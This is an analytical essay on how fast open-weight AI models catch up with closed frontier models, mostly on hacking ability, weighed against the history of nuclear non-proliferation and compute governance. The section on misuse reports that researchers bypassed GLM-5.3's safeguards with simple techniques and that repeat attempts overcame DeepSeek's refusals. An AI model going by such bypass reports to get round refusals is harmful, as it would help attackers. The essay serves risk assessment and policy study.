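In 2026 the forecasts became more specific. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic expected this ability to spread to many other models and make such attacks much easier, its researchers wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In June Andrew Strait, a senior official at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), said open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that open models could soon match Mythos.

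None of these statements includes a prediction of how many countries will train frontier models, so that version of the forecast is hard to score. The claims about a fixed capability are easier to check because researchers can measure how long an open model takes to match a closed one.

### Weights, compute and copied answers

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the models through the developers' own systems, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights.

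Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this once people are running copies on private machines, and those users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Published weights also have no physical bottleneck. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on one, enriched uranium.

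Developers who want to train their own models benefit when a given result takes less computing power, or compute. Kembery cites an estimate by Brown and Hernandez that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models falls faster, halving every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 13 months.

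Over five years, halving every 8.4 months would cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 140. The ends of that range would give a factor of about 25 or about 2,600. Kembery also cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, that the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. Under Ho's central estimate, this would also require the price of computing to fall by a factor of seven. Kembery infers that by 2029 someone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for about the price of a family car.

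A developer can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Kembery reports that the Phi models matched or beat some models with about twice as many parameters.

Imitating a model may pass on only some of its abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did far worse than the leading American models at building cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests a possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, imitators have few examples to learn from, so safeguards may slow the spread of that skill even while general ability spreads quickly.

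### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

A fall in the compute needed for a given result does not by itself bring followers closer to the frontier. Suppose a leading company has a hundred times as much compute as a small rival, and the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. The rival can match today's best model after between six and seven halvings, or about 56 months. By then the leader can also get a hundred times as much out of its own computers, and it still has a hundred times as much compute as the rival.

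The delay is the halving time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the leader's compute budget to the rival's. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about 28 months.

Real delays have been much shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2025, scores 142.0. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight update of its R1 model, which scores 142.2. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth of the training compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8.4 months, an eightfold saving should have taken about two years.

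General progress in efficiency therefore cannot fully explain this case. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently than Anthropic did, or learned from published methods and other models' answers. A single score may also miss differences between the models. Whatever the reason, Kembery's projections from falling compute requirements could underestimate how quickly developers who can learn from the leaders will catch up.

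### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it.

The result depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times with resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. That rule favours open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November,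 so by score alone the open model was at least five months behind.

Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch cannot score a model without enough public results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

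AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, and only on hacking. In one set of tests, it gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

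AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. Its main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about twenty machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's published range of four to seven months comes from these comparisons.

DeepSeek's model falls outside that range on the long attack. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on sustained attacks was probably longer than seven months. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

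Newer measurements have not shortened the estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a September result that open models trailed by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on an Epoch index of hacking ability.

| Source | Published | What it measured | Lag |
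|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
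| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found the gap in hacking ability narrowing, while Epoch found the gap in general ability widening slightly. The tests and the criteria for having caught up also differ, so the change from three months to four, or from seven to six, may mean little. But every estimate is under a year, which strongly supports the claim that a given capability soon becomes openly available.

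### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the latest advances. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and GLM-5.2 had matched only models from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking at its release but well below the best closed American models.

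Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared how well the two models could build attacks against the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). That difference is too small to show that either model is better. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

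Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. Its finding has some independent support, since CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Barry's figure of six to seven months is less dramatic. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release, that gives January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. In that case, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview at one kind of task but was still behind it in hacking as a whole.

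Either way, Figueiredo's report in June that open models could soon match Mythos was at least partly right within three months.

### What has stayed concentrated

So far, only a few companies train the best models. In Epoch's data, the leading closed models are American and the leading open ones are Chinese. Toner says the computing clusters used for frontier training may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Kembery points out that such clusters are expensive and hard to hide, and that very few companies make the chips. This evidence gives little support to a forecast that many countries will soon be training frontier models.

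However, capability has spread even though compute is concentrated. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro in 2026 with less than half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. It estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about fifty times as much compute as V4-Pro. Yet Kimi K2.5, an open model released about six months later, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with roughly an eightieth of the compute. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have used about eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

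Companies can also restrict who uses a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But restricting access to one model does not stop another company from building an equally capable one. According to Anthropic, the head start lasted about four months.

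Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. A company can lengthen it by delaying release, but another company can end it by publishing its model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover the hacking risks of certain closed models but apparently not those of open ones.

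### Could anyone misuse an open model?

Safeguards on the leading open models do little to prevent misuse. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. AISI met almost no resistance from the open models it tested. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusal.

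Price is not much of a barrier either. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of compute.

Running a large model privately is harder. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. Few people own that equipment, though many could rent it. Smaller models are also catching up. Epoch found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. Toner had allowed a couple of years for that gap.

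It is less clear that an unskilled person could use these models to do serious damage. AISI's simulated networks had no one defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic's researchers took part in some of its tests of GLM-5.3. Such experiments show that experts can get a cheap model to do dangerous work, but do not measure what a beginner could achieve against a well-defended company.

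Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, arguing that criminals can change their methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Defenders may also have access to better closed models than attackers. Toner thinks this advantage can help somewhat in some cases, but sees it as one part of a wider effort that includes non-AI measures, such as plans for recovering from major cyberattacks.

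None of these measurements covers biological weapons, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that preparations should begin. A novice with a capable open model would still need materials and a laboratory, so even if open models lagged very little behind the leading ones, not everyone would be able to make a biological weapon.

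## Does the nuclear record count against forecasts of AI proliferation?

Experts wrongly forecast that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly, which is one reason to doubt similar forecasts about AI. Knowledge of how to build the bomb did spread, and even poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea eventually built one. About two dozen countries keep some of the means to make nuclear weapons as a hedge, but only nine have the weapons. Robichaud sums up the lesson for AI in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*: "The possible is not inevitable." He contrasts this with a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who paraphrased the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible".

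This argument is about how people forecast, so it holds even if AI does not resemble a bomb. Someone who sees a dangerous ability becoming cheaper and more common can easily imagine everyone using it, but will find it harder to imagine thousands of separate decisions not to. Kennedy and others who reasoned this way about the bomb were well informed, yet Kennedy's figures for 1975 were more than twice the actual number of nuclear-armed states. Claims that dangerous AI will inevitably spread deserve less trust because of that failure.

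Robichaud cites Yusuf's finding that "an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies" from 1949 to 1964 suggested that the bomb's spread was inevitable. But by 1963 both the American intelligence agencies and Beaton and Maddox expected few new nuclear powers. The forecasts that failed worst assumed that every country able to build a bomb would build one. The nuclear record weakens an AI forecast only to the extent that the forecast also assumes that everyone able to build the technology will do so.

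Some AI forecasts do not require guessing at anyone's intentions. The claim that open models match a closed model's abilities within a year, for example, rests on measurements of what has already happened. But the further claim that this will lead to widespread harm depends on what people want to do with the models.

### Treating chips like uranium

Other writers use the nuclear record as a model for policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they have done with fissile material, and "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

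Under their plan, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence that named the buyer. Inspectors would check that the chips' locations matched the records, with help from tamper-evident cameras in data centres. A chip could also use the timing of signals from several known places to determine which country it was in, and shut down if someone had smuggled it there. AI companies would protect their models' weights from theft, check who their customers were and build in safeguards against misuse. Governments would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

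The plan treats states and rogue actors differently. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, much as the fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers. Rogue actors are less predictable, so the plan tries to limit what they can do. It does not try to protect model weights from a rival superpower's spies, because that could take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

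Hendrycks and colleagues accept that several states will have powerful AI, and they assume that dangerous models will reach terrorists unless governments act. They conclude from nuclear history that controls can work. Robichaud also credits controls but puts more weight on the governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it. Which explanation applies to AI depends on which causes of nuclear restraint are also present for AI.

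Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that this history can be useful despite critics' objection that the technologies differ too much. It gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and examples of what fails, such as the early American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Researchers can also learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

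That is a good defence of studying the history, but it does not support the inference that AI will spread as little as the bomb did. That inference would also require the causes to be similar.

### An input that governments can withhold

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American security researchers, reject the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). One of their main objections is that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can refuse to sell.

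The nearest equivalent is computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this gives governments enough control. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, think Chinese companies may eventually make comparable chips, and note that better algorithms can improve a model without better chips.

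One reply is that the chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear supply. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of goods with both civil and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The paper concludes that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies.

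But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up. Large data centres are easier to find, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to spot undeclared ones. Hatz describes a 2023 study by Baker, who argued that checking an AI agreement might be no harder than past nuclear verification if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

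Horowitz and Kahn also object that export controls only delay competitors. Nuclear controls also mostly just delayed countries, and Pakistan still got the bomb. But those delays could last years, while open AI models now follow the leading closed ones within months.

The comparison with uranium fails when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, with chips as the centrifuges, but finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Every new bomb needs its own fissile material, whereas anyone can copy a published model without repeating the training, and a person with moderate expertise can then use it. Controls on chips can still make it harder to run many copies of a large model, but they can no longer keep people from obtaining the result of training, the most expensive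 step.

### Who wants the capability?

Many governments that could have built a bomb had good reasons not to. A company or government that can train a leading AI model has less reason to hold back, because it can sell the model or use it for ordinary work. Capability is therefore a better guide to how many will train such models than it was, in 1963, to how many countries would build a bomb.

Misuse is different, because most people who run an open model don't want to attack anyone. A forecast that counted them all as potential attackers would repeat Healey's mistake. Toner lists the steps in the reasoning behind AI nonproliferation, and one is that the world contains enough bad actors, such as terrorist groups. That claim about intent needs its own evidence.

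Countries would also sacrifice more by forgoing advanced AI than they did by forgoing the bomb, because AI has more civilian uses. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. Canada could run reactors without building a bomb, but a country that gave up advanced AI because of its dangers would lose most of the benefits too. The dangerous capabilities are also hard to remove, because a model that can find software flaws for an owner to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker.

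Governments might avoid this problem by restricting only a few abilities. For example, a ban on publishing models with expert-level skill in virology would not affect most business uses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may make people less safe, but accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

Horowitz and Kahn add that a nuclear weapon has "binary" value, meaning that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because France and India both took years to get from a first explosion to a usable force. Still, people can roughly agree on how many states have nuclear weapons, but not on what makes a country an AI power, so anyone forecasting AI proliferation has to name a particular capability for the forecast to be checkable.

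### Cost and protection

Forecasters in the 1960s often estimated the cost of a first nuclear explosion but left out the cost of bombers and missiles. Forecasters of AI misuse can make a similar mistake if they count only the price of the model. Someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would also need a laboratory, materials and practical skill. For some cyberattacks, though, a computer and an internet connection may be enough besides the model, so a forecast based on the model's price would leave out less.

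Falling costs may also do more to spread AI than they did to spread nuclear weapons, because copying a published model costs almost nothing. Training the best models is more like building a full nuclear force, because the cost of staying at the frontier keeps rising.

Security guarantees may have helped to restrain West Germany and Japan. They have no exact AI equivalent, but a promise of access to AI might have a similar effect. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from non-members.

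*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds the same bargain in the NPT, under which states accept limits on dangerous capabilities in return for access to useful ones. It considers the treaty and its inspections the most successful model available, despite their failure to stop North Korea. A government that could rely on an ally's models would have less need to train its own. But it would have to trust the ally not to cut it off, much as West Germany had to trust the United States to keep troops there. Such a bargain would do little to restrain terrorists, because they have no alliance to lose.

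### Restraint among thirty states and a million users

When many more people have a dangerous capability, restraint by nearly all of them gives less protection. Suppose thirty states can build a bomb and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The expected number of new nuclear states is 30 × 0.10, or 3. Now suppose a million people can use a dangerous AI model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it. The expected number of misusers is 1,000,000 × 0.00001, or 10. Each person is ten thousand times less likely to act than each state, but the expected number of misusers is more than three times the expected number of new nuclear states.

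The table below adds two variations. The last column assumes that the actors decide independently.

| Who has the capability | Chance that each one acts | Expected number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 states | 10% | 3 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 users | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 users, after halving the chance | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 specialists | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

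In this example, halving every user's chance of misusing the model still leaves five people who misuse it. Limiting the capability to a thousand specialists makes any misuse unlikely, even though each specialist is as likely to misuse it as each of the original users. This is the reason for limiting rogue actors' capabilities instead of relying on their restraint.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true chance that a user will try to cause serious harm. If it were 1 in 10 million, a million users would include an expected 0.1 misusers, far fewer than the three nuclear states. The totals also measure different things. A new nuclear state has acquired a weapon, and no state has used one in war since 1945, whereas a misuser has already tried to do harm. But many attempts would fail. If one in a hundred succeeded, ten misusers would carry out an expected 0.1 successful attacks.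 That might be tolerable if each attack shut down one company's computers for a week, but not if each started a pandemic.

### If the bomb had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an alternate history he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have struggled to keep such a discovery secret. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to explain the danger, and each explanation would have spread the idea.

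If a government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. The government could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see the result would have destroyed many cities.

In this imaginary history, governments are no more reckless than the real ones, and people have the same motives. The only difference is that the bomb is easy to make, which is enough to turn a limited spread into a catastrophe. Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." The limited spread of nuclear weapons therefore owed a great deal to the difficulty of producing fissile material.

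The history of terrorist groups supports this conclusion. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. No non-state group is known to have had a nuclear weapon. Canada and Sweden are evidence of restraint because they could have built a bomb and chose not to. Aum Shinrikyo is not, because it wanted a bomb and could not get one, and forecasts of catastrophic AI misuse are mostly about people like its members.

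Bostrom thinks a weapon within reach of a small group would destroy civilisation only if it could do enough harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could release a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. AI forecasters therefore have to consider how much harm one success would do as well as how easy success is.

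### Watching people instead of factories

Bostrom argues that restraint would not be enough if a technology were both easy to use and devastating. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, and that the threat of punishment would not stop them. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is eight thousand. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people through persuasion might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person might be enough if the technology were sufficiently destructive.

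Bostrom concludes that governments might need to watch everyone. In one scenario, each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such surveillance could help despots survive and make people afraid to hold unpopular opinions. He says little about these dangers because he considers them well known, and he leaves open whether any technology will ever make such measures necessary. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards "easy nukes" and warns against relying too much on governance.

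Nuclear inspectors could focus on reactors, enrichment plants and separation plants, because a bomb required them, and ignore almost everybody else. Rules for large AI data centres could work in a similar way, but rules meant to stop every misuse of a copied model would have to cover people's own computers, which would make them much more intrusive than the nuclear controls.

Bostrom also describes milder measures for technologies that are hard to use at first. If only specialists in certain laboratories could use a dangerous discovery, screening the staff could reduce the risk for several years while governments prepared other defences. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Such a measure could protect against biological misuse even after a model's weights were public, because it would control a physical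 step the attacker still needed.

### States that train models and people who copy them

The nuclear precedent is most relevant to forecasts that many countries will train frontier AI models. Few actors can do it, the data centres are expensive and visible, and governments can bargain over chips. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds a similar pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, whose use spread quickly while production stayed concentrated. A forecast that fifteen or twenty countries will soon be training the best models deserves some of the suspicion now given to Kennedy's nuclear forecast.

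Even here, the nuclear precedent fits AI only loosely. Governments have stronger commercial reasons to want advanced AI than most had to want a bomb, and private companies do most of the work. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Hatz reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit further spread. Boudreaux thinks a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Robichaud is more hopeful about weak early rules, since the nuclear ones took about three decades to become strong. However, AI models could improve a great deal in that much time.

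The nuclear record is much weaker evidence about individuals who use copied models. A government can persuade another government to give up its weapons, but nobody can find and delete every copy of a published model. Forecasts of widespread misuse could still prove wrong, though for different reasons than the nuclear forecasts did. Models might help beginners less than people fear, for example, or defenders might repair their systems faster.

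### How much one precedent can show

Nuclear weapons are a single, unusual case. Robichaud himself lists them among the inventions of the 1940s, along with jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers. Someone who predicted in 1945 that all five would spread around the world would have been wrong only about nuclear weapons.

The estimated chance that the next powerful technology will spread widely depends heavily on which past cases one counts. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple rule for small samples, estimates this chance by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed cases. The result is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33 per cent, if one counts only the bomb, and (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 71 per cent, if one counts all five inventions. Neither figure is a sound estimate for AI, because Robichaud chose the five as illustrations and microwave ovens have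 little in common with weapons.

Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe on the difficulty of learning from a single case, and Ord on the lack of any alternative history for comparison. Nobody can observe what would have happened after 1945 without American alliances or the NPT, or determine how much the warnings themselves helped prevent proliferation. The nuclear case refutes the claim that every powerful technology must spread to everyone able to build it, but a single case can't show how often such technologies fail to spread. It is also weaker evidence about the spread of a given AI capability than direct measurements of how quickly open models acquire it.
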